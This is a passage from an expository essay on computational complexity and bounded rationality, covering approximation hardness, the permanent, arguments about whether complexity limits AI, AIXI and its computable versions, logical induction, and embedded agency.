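Some cognitive scientists hold that human thinking is a form of Bayesian inference. When critics object that exact inference is intractable, a common answer is that the brain approximates. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij (2011) argued in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* that this answer is not enough by itself, because approximating those inferences is generally intractable too. They do not deny that brains approximate, but they argue that a theorist has to say which restrictions on the problem make the approximation fast, and then check that the problems people actually face satisfy them.

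One such restriction is that influences are local. Suppose each yes-or-no variable in an 18 by 18 grid is directly related only to its neighbors. The grid has 2^324 states, but an agent can compute an exact answer by sweeping across it one square at a time, keeping a table only for the 18 squares on the boundary between the processed and unprocessed parts. The table has 2^18 entries, and the whole sweep takes around 10^8 operations, which a laptop can do in a second. The difficulty depends on the width of the boundary rather than the number of variables, and this method would reach the limit only on a grid somewhat more than 300 squares wide. Treewidth is a suitable measure of this width for any network. A tree has a treewidth of 1, which is why the 663-number model was so easy to use.

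Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued in 2010 that small treewidth is also necessary, in the sense that no method can do fast exact inference on arbitrary networks with large treewidth. Their proof assumed the exponential time hypothesis, so it no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

Optimization problems vary widely in how closely they can be approximated. In the traveling salesman problem, guaranteeing a tour within a thousand times the length of the shortest is NP-hard if the distances can be any numbers. But when the cities are points on a flat map, a polynomial-time method can get within any fixed percentage of the shortest tour.

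For some problems, theorists know almost exactly how good a fast approximation can be. Suppose someone wants to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a polynomial-time method that always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. Whether a better guarantee was possible depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than one standard technique is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee 88% for every network, though an agent may still do much better on most networks.

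### The permanent of a matrix

The permanent of a matrix shows both sides of this clearly. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column. The only difference is that about half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. The number of products grows very fast with the size of the matrix, and a 13 × 13 matrix has more than six billion, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

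Suppose a matrix has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 wherever the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. Its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do, because each product in the permanent's sum corresponds to one assignment and is 1 if every worker can do their assigned job and 0 otherwise.

The determinant is easy to compute because some of its terms have minus signs. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged, because the new products cancel in pairs, so a program can turn most of the entries into zeros and finish in about n³ steps. The permanent has no minus signs, so these products don't cancel, and the best known exact methods take about 2^n steps.

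In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in polynomially many steps. Theorists write this as VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the families of polynomials that such methods can compute efficiently, and VNP is a larger group that includes the permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved the conjecture on November 23, 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that an n × n permanent needs at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) steps, where Ω hides a constant. The theorem covers every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent equals the determinant because plus and minus are the same.

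This bound grows faster than any polynomial but is far below 2^n. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound for a matrix with 1,000 rows would be about three million steps, fewer than the determinant takes. So the theorem does not show that computing the permanent takes more than 10^100 operations for any matrix an agent is likely to meet. People believe a 1,000-row permanent is out of reach because decades of research have not found a method that takes far fewer than 2^n steps.

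The permanent is easier to approximate than to compute exactly. *A Polynomial-Time Approximation Algorithm for the Permanent of a Matrix with Nonnegative Entries* (Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda, 2004) shows how to estimate it to within any chosen percentage, with a small chance of failure. The algorithm starts with a matrix of all ones, whose permanent is exactly n! because every worker can do every job. It then gradually lowers the entries that should be zero. At each stage, it samples assignments by randomly making small changes to the current one, and uses the samples to estimate the factor by which the permanent has shrunk. Multiplying n! by all these factors gives the estimate.

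Later versions take about n^7 steps, which for 1,000 rows is 10^21. That is expensive, but today's largest training runs use more. Ignoring constants, 10^100 operations would go this far:

| Task | Largest matrix |
|---|---|
| Exact permanent, adding up every product | about 70 rows |
| Exact permanent, best known methods | about 320 rows |
| Approximate permanent, no negative entries | about 10^14 rows |
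| Exact determinant | about 10^33 rows |

A fair sample of the products is enough to estimate the total because no entry is negative, so every product adds to it. When a matrix has entries of mixed sign, huge products can nearly cancel, and a sample is little help in estimating what remains. For these matrices, estimating the permanent's size even to within a factor of two is as hard as computing it exactly.

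A program can also quickly tell whether the permanent is zero by checking whether any complete assignment of workers to jobs exists. But it is hard to tell whether a 3-SAT formula has any solutions, and any estimate of their number with a guaranteed percentage error would reveal this.

### Where P versus NP stands

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but proving it doesn't settle P ≠ NP, because methods restricted to adding and multiplying may be much weaker than ordinary programs, which can also inspect individual bits. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reports that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. He considers it possible that a proof of P ≠ NP will follow soon. Fortnow disagrees. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational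 Complexity, 2026), he writes that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. His confidence that machines won't find one seems hard to justify, given how many problems AI solved during 2026.

Whether P equals NP may matter less for bounded agents than the question's fame suggests. Fortnow points out that P might equal NP but the method that proves it could be too slow to use, or P might differ from NP while existing programs handle the cases people care about. The question concerns polynomial time, and Recht (2026) complains in *Galactus the Devourer* that computer science never rigorously defined efficiency. Jack Edmonds looked up "efficient" in a dictionary in 1965 when he needed a term for this property, and settled for calling his own method "good".

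### Does complexity cap AI?

Several writers have argued from such results that AI can never get far ahead of people. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, supposed that designing a mind takes effort proportional to the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI, so there would be no runaway growth.

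The general argument is that most important tasks are intractable, so even a far more powerful agent can solve only slightly larger cases than people can, and gains only slightly from doing so. The arithmetic is right for exhaustive search, where a million times more computing power lets an agent handle only 20 more yes-or-no variables.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that nearly every step of the argument fails. Few real tasks demand an exact answer in the worst case. People have solved a traveling salesman problem with 85,900 cities exactly, and found a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest. Growth rates also leave out constant factors, so two agents facing the same growth rate can differ a thousandfold in speed. An agent can acquire more hardware or change the task, as when a warehouse owner paints lines on the floor for robots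 to follow. Small advantages can have large effects, especially when they add up over time or across many copies of an AI.

Gwern's reply refutes the argument as a general cap. Generalized to boards of any size, chess and Go are harder than 3-SAT by the usual theoretical measures, yet programs have long beaten every human at both on ordinary boards. An AI that competes with people needs better approximations than theirs, and hardness results do not show that human approximations are close to the best possible. For some problems they are close, since no one, however intelligent, can shorten the 1.9-million-city tour by more than 0.05%. The size of an AI's advantage therefore has to be worked out task by task.

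*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, from the investment firm Pebblebed, is more hopeful about hard problems. It claims that any AI will face intractable problems, as people do, and that engineers could build barriers from them, as cryptographers do. But an NP-hardness proof only shows how hard a problem is relative to others. It is still a conjecture that any of these problems is hard in absolute terms, and the exponential time hypothesis was also a conjecture that many experts trusted. A barrier must also be hard in the particular case an AI faces, which worst-case results do not guarantee.

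A more ambitious argument holds that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer with an ideal learning method and unlimited examples of what people do in various situations. The engineer wants a program whose behavior is human-like slightly more often than chance. They prove that no tractable method can always find such a program when one exists, unless randomized programs can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The proof starts from the known NP-hard problem of distinguishing data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than guessing. A fast method for the engineer's task would also solve that problem.

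Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) identifies the gap in the proof. The problem known to be hard allows for data constructed to be as hard to learn from as possible. The theorem carries over to human behavior only if human behavior can be like such data, which the proof assumes without justification. Because the construction isn't specific to people, the same argument applied to photographs and their labels, instead of situations and human responses, would also imply that no machine can learn to recognize cats, although neural networks have done so for years.

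Guerzhoy thinks the proof would be difficult to repair. A repaired version would need a mathematical definition of human-like behavior narrow enough to exclude artificial puzzles, and it would have to account for how real learning methods favor some patterns over others. A network that favors the kinds of patterns people produce could succeed on human data while failing on the constructed data in the proof.

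## Agents defined with unlimited computing power and their computable versions

A Bayesian agent needs a list of possible worlds, with a starting credence in each, before it can learn anything. If computing power were unlimited, the list could include every world that a computer program can simulate. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a list for prediction in 1964, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, an agent that also acts. No computer can run either, so researchers have looked for versions that keep as much of the theory as possible and need only finite resources.

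### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs for some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. Each program prints a string of bits, and the agent has to predict the next bit from the bits so far. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Short programs therefore count for more than long ones. The prior probability of a string x is

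M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x.

Suppose the machine had only three programs:

| Program | Length | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 01010101… | 1/8 |
| B | 3 bits | 00000000… | 1/8 |
| C | 5 bits | 01011111… | 1/32 |

An agent that has seen 0101 can rule out B. A has four times the weight of C, so the agent gives A a credence of 0.8 and C 0.2. A prints 0 next and C prints 1, so the agent expects a 0 with probability 0.8.

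A predictor that uses the full prior learns quickly, even though the prior covers infinitely many programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a limit on the predictor's total error when a program, possibly using random numbers, generates the data. The squared errors in the predicted probabilities should add up to no more than about 0.69 K, however long the data continue. If K is 1,000 bits, the average squared error over a million predictions should be below 0.0007.

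### How AIXI chooses

AIXI uses the same weights for programs that take the agent's actions as input and print what the agent observes and how much reward it gets. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice at step t as

aₜ* = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last term is the weight of a program q. The sum in front of it covers every program that, given the actions a₁ to aₜ₊ₘ, prints exactly the observations o and rewards r of the agent's past and of one possible future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future, from now until m steps ahead. The remaining terms alternate between averaging over what the agent might see next (Σ) and choosing the best action in response (max). The argmax at the front returns the first action of the best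 plan.

For example, suppose only two programs fit the agent's past. In both, pressing a red button always gives a reward of 2. Pressing a blue button gives 0 in the first program, which is 3 bits long, and 5 in the second, which is 4 bits long. Because the first program is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight of the second, so the credences are 2/3 and 1/3. With one press left, the expected reward is 2 for red and 5/3 for blue, so AIXI presses red.

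With two presses left, pressing red twice yields a total reward of 4. Pressing blue first reveals which program is right. If blue gives a reward, the agent presses it again for a total of 10. If not, it switches to red for a total of 2. The average total is ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 2, or about 4.7, so AIXI presses blue first. It explores here without a separate exploration rule because the information is worth more than the reward it gives up.

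AIXI's formula ignores computing time. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher that an eavesdropper can break by factoring a large public number. A program that factors the number and then decrypts the message is short, so AIXI would learn to read such messages after very little experience, even though the factoring might take longer than the age of the universe.

### What theorists have proved about AIXI

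AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions about as efficiently as Solomonoff's prior predicts a string, if its environment is among the programs it considers. It may not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Hutter expected AIXI to be optimal in a strong sense but found that no agent can match the best policy in every environment. For example, one environment might give a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent's first action is 0, and no reward if it is 1. Another might do the reverse. The agent has to choose its first action before it can find out which environment it is in.

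Hutter therefore proved a weaker result, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. Even doing nothing is Pareto optimal, because some environment rewards it and punishes everything else. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other agent.

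### Why no computer can run AIXI

A computer can approach Solomonoff's prior from below. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds a program's weight to the total whenever the output matches the data. But a program that has printed nothing after a trillion steps may print the right string later, or it may run forever. Turing proved that no general method can tell these cases apart, so the computer can't calculate how much weight is still missing.

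Some uncomputable quantities are limit computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal must be at least limit computable to be useful for practical research. They prove that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, is not limit computable.

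Two problems keep AIXI from being limit computable. First, two actions may be exactly equally good. AIXI may then take either, but a computer that estimates both values ever more closely can never confirm that they are equal. Second, when AIXI plans for an unlimited future, the original definition counts only futures in which the environment never stops, which no finite calculation can check. Leike and Hutter solve the first problem by accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best, and the second by adding up rewards step by step, whether or not the environment stops later. The resulting agent is limit computable. It can act on its current guess at any time, but it cannot know how good that guess is.

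### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine it is written for, but this hardly matters for prediction. If a translator of c bits lets one machine run a second machine's programs, the shortest program for any output is at most c bits longer on the first machine than on the second, and the number of additional errors stays below a fixed limit.

AIXI has no such protection, because its beliefs affect which evidence it collects. Leike and Hutter show how to build a reference machine that makes AIXI follow almost any policy, such as never pressing a button. This machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once it deviates. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment makes exactly the same predictions as the normal ones, so no observation can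 lower the agent's credence in it. Suppose that credence is 99% and AIXI measures expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01, and AIXI keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

The same construction affects a measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg, which scores agents by their average reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine, but it can score close to the minimum if the measure uses a different one. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) concludes more generally that it makes no sense to rate the intelligence of software apart from whatever interprets it.

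The harmful machines are contrived, and these proofs do not show that AIXI would behave as badly on a machine that resembled an ordinary programming language. But theorists have no agreed way to tell a natural machine from a contrived one.

Extra exploration can eventually free an agent from a false belief that some action is disastrous. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), one suitable method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. However, this exploration can also lead the agent into an actual disaster. The method guarantees only that the agent will eventually act optimally from whatever situation it has reached, and an agent that can never get another reward meets that standard whatever it does.

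### Limiting the length and running time of programs

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. These programs are complete agents, not models of the world. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

AIXItl follows the program with the highest reward estimate, so a program with inflated estimates would always be selected. To prevent this, AIXItl admits a program only if it has a proof that the program never overestimates its reward. It finds these proofs before it starts acting, by checking every string up to a certain length. Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimates are then at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has such a proof. This result does not cover programs that act well but lack a proof.

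AIXItl takes about t · 2^l steps per decision, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the maximum number of steps each program can run. If l is 332 and t is 1, one decision takes about 10^100 operations, yet 332 bits is only about 41 characters of text, roughly one short line of code. The search for proofs takes even longer. Checking every proof of L bits takes around L² · 2^L steps, so 10^100 operations would cover proofs of up to about 315 bits, and Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs they concern. He concludes that AIXItl could run in toy environments at best, and that removing the factor of 2^l without giving up generality would almost certainly be very difficult.

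Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, has the same factor. It applies to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as 3-SAT. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a share of the time equal to its weight, 2^−ℓ, and stops when one of them prints a correct solution. If a program of ℓ bits finds a solution in T steps, Levin search needs at most about T · 2^ℓ steps. The factor does not depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search's running time grows at the same rate as that of the best possible program. If P equals NP, Levin search already solves every satisfiable 3-SAT formula in polynomial time.

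Levin search can take 2^l times as many steps as the l-bit program it has to match, which makes it impractical unless that program is very short. A 100-bit program that finishes in a billion steps, about a second on an ordinary computer, could take Levin search 10^39 steps to match. Hutter found a way to replace the factor of 2^l with a fixed number of extra steps, but that number is even larger.

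Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, gives less weight to programs that are longer or take longer to run, instead of imposing a fixed limit. If one of two equally long programs takes twice as long to print the data, it counts half as much. This makes the prior computable, because programs that run for a very long time have so little weight that an agent can ignore them and still know how large the error is. But the known ways of computing it take time that grows at least exponentially with the amount of data.

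The speed prior also changes which worlds the agent expects. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that a short program may need a lot of computation to produce its output, and that a program that produces the same output with less computation may have to be much longer. For example, the rules of chess fit into a short program and determine the result of every endgame. A program that computes the results from the rules is short but slow, while one that stores them in a table is long but fast. Solomonoff's prior strongly favors the short program, and the speed prior favors it less or not at all.

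### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues instead replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller class of models, called context trees. A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits. It might check the last bit, then the one before that if the last bit was a 1, and so on until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf stores how many times a 0 or a 1 came next when the tree reached that leaf before. If the counts are a zeros and b ones, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), so three ones and one zero give 0.7. As in Solomonoff's prior, a tree that takes more bits to describe starts with less weight.

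There are 26 trees that use at most the last three bits, but about 10^181 that use at most the last ten, so an agent could never go through them one by one. The agent can still compute the weighted average over all of them exactly, because different trees share the same branches. At each branching point, it averages two predictions, one from stopping there and one from looking back another bit. Most of the experiments let the trees use up to the last 96 bits, in which case a new bit of data affects only the 97 points along a single path.

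Planning needed an approximation too. In a version of the video game Pac-Man, each step involves 2 bits of action, 16 of observation and 8 of reward, so a search four steps ahead could involve up to 2^104 futures, or about 10^31. The agent instead used Monte Carlo tree search, sampling 500 futures per move from its own model and concentrating on the actions that had done well in earlier samples.

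The researchers tested the agent on eight small problems and on Pac-Man. In one problem, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze and senses only the walls next to it. In another, gold lies behind one door and a tiger behind the other, and listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. The agent also played tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. It started without knowing the rules of any of them. On all eight small problems it came close to optimal play, on a single workstation:

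| Problem | Steps of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The agent matched or beat two rival learning methods of the time on the problems where they could be compared. In a harder version of the tiger problem, where the agent has to stand up before it can open a door, it averaged 3.97 points per step with the full tree search, which looks several steps ahead, and −0.97 with a simpler method that planned only the first move and chose the rest at random. The two planning methods did about equally well on most of the other problems.

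The Pac-Man maze had about 10^60 possible states, and the agent could not see most of it. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are harmless.

This was an advance in 2009, because nobody had previously built a practical agent directly from the theory of AIXI. But Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They also had to make it explore by acting at random, because exploring as AIXI's formula prescribes requires planning too far ahead.

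### Reasoning under uncertainty about logic

AIXI's definition also assumes that the agent knows what every program will print. This is a case of logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Savage's puzzle about betting on a digit of pi arises from the same assumption.

The assumption follows from the laws of probability, which require an agent to be at least as confident of B as of A whenever A implies B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating anything. A bounded agent is ordinarily uncertain about such claims, and can reduce that uncertainty by thinking more, without any new observation.

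Garrabrant and colleagues replace the requirement with a weaker one, which they describe in terms of a market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Every day the agent posts a price for each sentence, and a price of 50 cents means its credence in the sentence is 50%. Meanwhile a separate process keeps proving theorems.

The traders in this market are programs that buy and sell at the agent's prices. On day n, a trader's computing time must be polynomial in n. A trader's shares have a possible value for each way of assigning true and false that is logically consistent with the theorems so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit the market.

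Many other properties follow from this criterion. Suppose the price of some sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time without ever owning more than one share. Its gains would have no limit, so each of a logical inductor's prices must converge.

Similar reasoning applies to digits of pi that are too far out for any trader to compute in time. If a tenth of these digits are sevens but the agent keeps pricing shares in "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader can sell them for an average profit of 10 cents each. A logical inductor therefore learns to price them at about 10 cents, unless some trader can find a pattern in the digits.

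Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it adds another trader to a list, caps every trader's losses, and combines the traders into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. For example, a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

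In the limit, the agent's prices obey the laws of probability, and the agent predicts at least as well as Solomonoff's prior. Its prices also come to reflect any pattern in mathematical truths that a polynomial-time program can describe, and they do so long before the relevant proofs are available.

But these guarantees barely constrain what the agent believes after any particular amount of computing. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so an agent could post absurd prices for the first 10^100 days and still be a logical inductor. If the algorithm lists traders in order of program length, a 332-bit trader doesn't join the market or affect prices until around day 10^100.

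A more efficient algorithm could not remove this problem entirely. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can give the time a logical inductor needs to become, for instance, 99% confident of a sentence that has a proof. Church and Turing showed that no program can decide whether any given sentence has a proof, but a program could do so if there were such a rule for every level of confidence, by waiting for the stated times and checking the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also cannot choose which questions to think about, which any agent with a fixed budget has to do.

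### Too slow or too narrow

Averaging over context trees takes little computation because the trees have so much in common. Programs in general have much less in common, since changing one bit of a program can change everything it does. Nobody knows a way to average over all programs of a given length that is much faster than running each of them. AIXItl and Levin search still consider all programs, so their running time includes a factor of 2^l, where l is the program length in bits. This is practical only if a very short program is good enough. A computer can run through the roughly 10^12 programs of 40 bits, but 40 bits is only five characters of text.

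Monte Carlo AIXI avoids that factor, but it depends on what kind of world it is in. Veness and colleagues prove that its predictions converge to the truth if what happens next depends only on a fixed number of recent steps and its trees look back far enough. Many simple worlds don't meet these conditions. Suppose a door opens only on the thousandth press of a button. A program can count the presses in a few lines of code, but a tree that looks back 96 bits can't distinguish the 999th press from the 500th, however much experience the agent has.

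Every computable version of AIXI described here is either far too slow or reliable only in worlds that fit its class of models, though no theorem rules out a method that is both fast and general.

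## Why an agent's model must be smaller than its world

Even a learning method that was both fast and general could not give an agent an exact model of its world, because the agent is part of that world. AIXI avoids this problem only because it is defined as being outside its environment, connected to it only by actions, observations and rewards. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. An embedded agent like Emmy is smaller than the world it models because it is only a part of that world.

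An agent with m bits of memory has 2^m possible memory states. If the world consists of that memory and one more bit, it has 2^(m+1) states, so the agent cannot have a different memory state for each state of the world. Adding memory does not help, because the added memory is also part of the world.

If the world follows simple laws, the agent can still hold a short description of it, and it can even store its own complete source code. But to find out what the world will do next, the agent has to run the description, and an exact run would include the agent running the description. The simulation would contain another simulation, which would contain another, and it could never get ahead of the real world.

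### Predicting oneself

Exact self-prediction can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose a program P can predict, for any agent, which of two buttons the agent will press. Someone could then build an agent that runs P to predict its own choice and then presses the button P didn't predict. P either gets this agent wrong or never finishes, so no program can correctly predict every agent that can run it.

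Faster hardware does not remove this limit. If P takes a million steps, the contrary agent takes a few more, and on a faster computer both finish sooner. A second, more powerful computer could predict the agent by simulating it, as long as the agent never received the result. But the same proof applies to any agent that runs on the second computer.

Few agents are this contrary, and a person who can have either $5 or $10 can safely predict taking the $10. But certainty about its own choice prevents a formal agent from comparing its options. To compare them, it has to calculate what would probably follow from each. If it is already certain that it will take the $5, taking the $10 has a probability of zero, and calculating what would follow from taking the $10 requires dividing by zero.

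Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that relies on proofs and does even worse. It takes the $5 if it can prove "taking $5 gives me $5, and taking $10 gives me nothing", and otherwise takes the $10. If it found such a proof, it would take the $5, and the statement would then be true. The second half would hold because the agent wouldn't take the $10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5, while an agent with less computing time would miss it and get the $10.

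### Learning when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Most guarantees for Bayesian learning, including those for AIXI's actions, depend on this assumption, but an embedded agent cannot rely on it.

Even without realizability, there is a limit to how much worse an agent can predict than any one of its hypotheses. If error is measured by how much each observation surprises the agent, in bits, then over any length of time its total error exceeds the hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/w), where w is the agent's prior credence in that hypothesis. An agent that starts with two equally likely hypotheses therefore never falls more than one bit behind the better one. But both may predict badly, and the agent's beliefs about which is right can be worthless.

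Suppose an agent watches flips of a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that the chance of heads is 40% or that it is 60%. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore moves up or down by about 0.405 with each flip, and because the coin is fair, it follows a random walk.

After n flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by around √n. After 10,000 flips the difference is around 100, which gives log-odds of about 40, or odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1. If there are 100 more heads than tails, the agent is practically certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, although only 50.5% of the flips were heads. If there are 100 more tails, it is just as certain of 40%. A difference of 12 is enough to make it 99% sure, and the chance that the difference is at least 12 after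 10,000 flips is about 91%.

Chance determines which answer the agent favors, and that answer can change. The counts of heads and tails have a 50% chance of being equal again by flip 20,000, and they are certain to be equal again eventually. The agent may be sure of one wrong answer for thousands of flips and later become just as sure of the other.

Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, describes the same effect with hypotheses of 45% and 55%, and explains why it is hard to avoid. Given enough data, Bayesian updating can detect even a tiny difference in how well two hypotheses fit because it keeps multiplying small differences, but when there is no real difference, it multiplies the noise.

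The effect can also occur with more than two hypotheses. In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, Autzen (2017) considers an agent that allows for every bias except those within some fixed distance of fair. Its credence that the coin favors heads still goes to either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Autzen adds that Bayesian learning usually behaves much better when one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others. If the coin actually landed heads 51% of the time, the agent in the first example would settle on 60%, a stable belief that is nine percentage points too high.

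An agent's beliefs can also swing forever when its hypotheses leave out a pattern in the world. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Brittany Gelb, 2025) gives the example of a sequence with one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. An agent that assumes independent flips of a coin with unknown bias estimates the chance of heads from the share of heads so far. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to that run's outcome, just before the sequence switches to the other. If it always bets on the more common outcome so far, it loses for the first third of every run.

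Sometimes an agent can do better by learning more slowly than Bayes's rule prescribes. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) study an agent that moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one after each observation. The fraction shrinks over time, for example to 1/n at the nth observation. They prove that the agent's predictions converge to those of the best mixture of its hypotheses. If a coin is fair and the agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, the best mixture weights them equally and predicts exactly 50%. The method assumes that observations are independent and come from a fixed source, and it finds the truth only if some mixture of the hypotheses matches it.

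### Whether the ideal is still a guide

Theorists can reply that nobody meant to run an ideal agent, and that studying one helps people understand the agents they can build. Demski and Garrabrant accept this in general, but they think embedded agents have to solve problems of a different kind, which a better approximation to AIXI would not solve.

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an earlier online version of part of their argument, went further and argued that calling a real agent an approximation of this type of ideal explains nothing. The ideal searches through all practical strategies and follows the best, while a real agent is one of those strategies. A strong chess player does not approximate the rule "consult all possible players and weight them by their past results", even if the moves are similar.

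Another commenter answered that perfect play in chess is also defined by an impossible search, yet cutting the search short, as Shannon proposed, works well in practice. The first commenter replied that this success comes from the particular procedure, since many procedures have the same ideal as their limit and some are useless when cut short. For example, ten terms of the best-known series for pi give 3.04, while four terms of one that converges faster give 3.1406. An ideal can therefore suggest a procedure, but someone still has to show that the shortened version works.

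### Planning for the worst case

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2020) proposes hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is 0" contains all distributions in which those bits are 0, whatever the values of the other bits. An agent can learn and use this fact even if the remaining bits come from a process far too complex for it to model. The agent scores each plan by its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set and chooses the plan with the highest score.

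Gelb illustrates the advantage with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor called Omega picks one to ask, and the agent may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes his answers have no influence on the truth, expects to gain 5 cents, so he accepts. But Omega foresees his answers and, if he would get either question wrong, asks that one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average (¾ × $1 − ¼ × $1.10).

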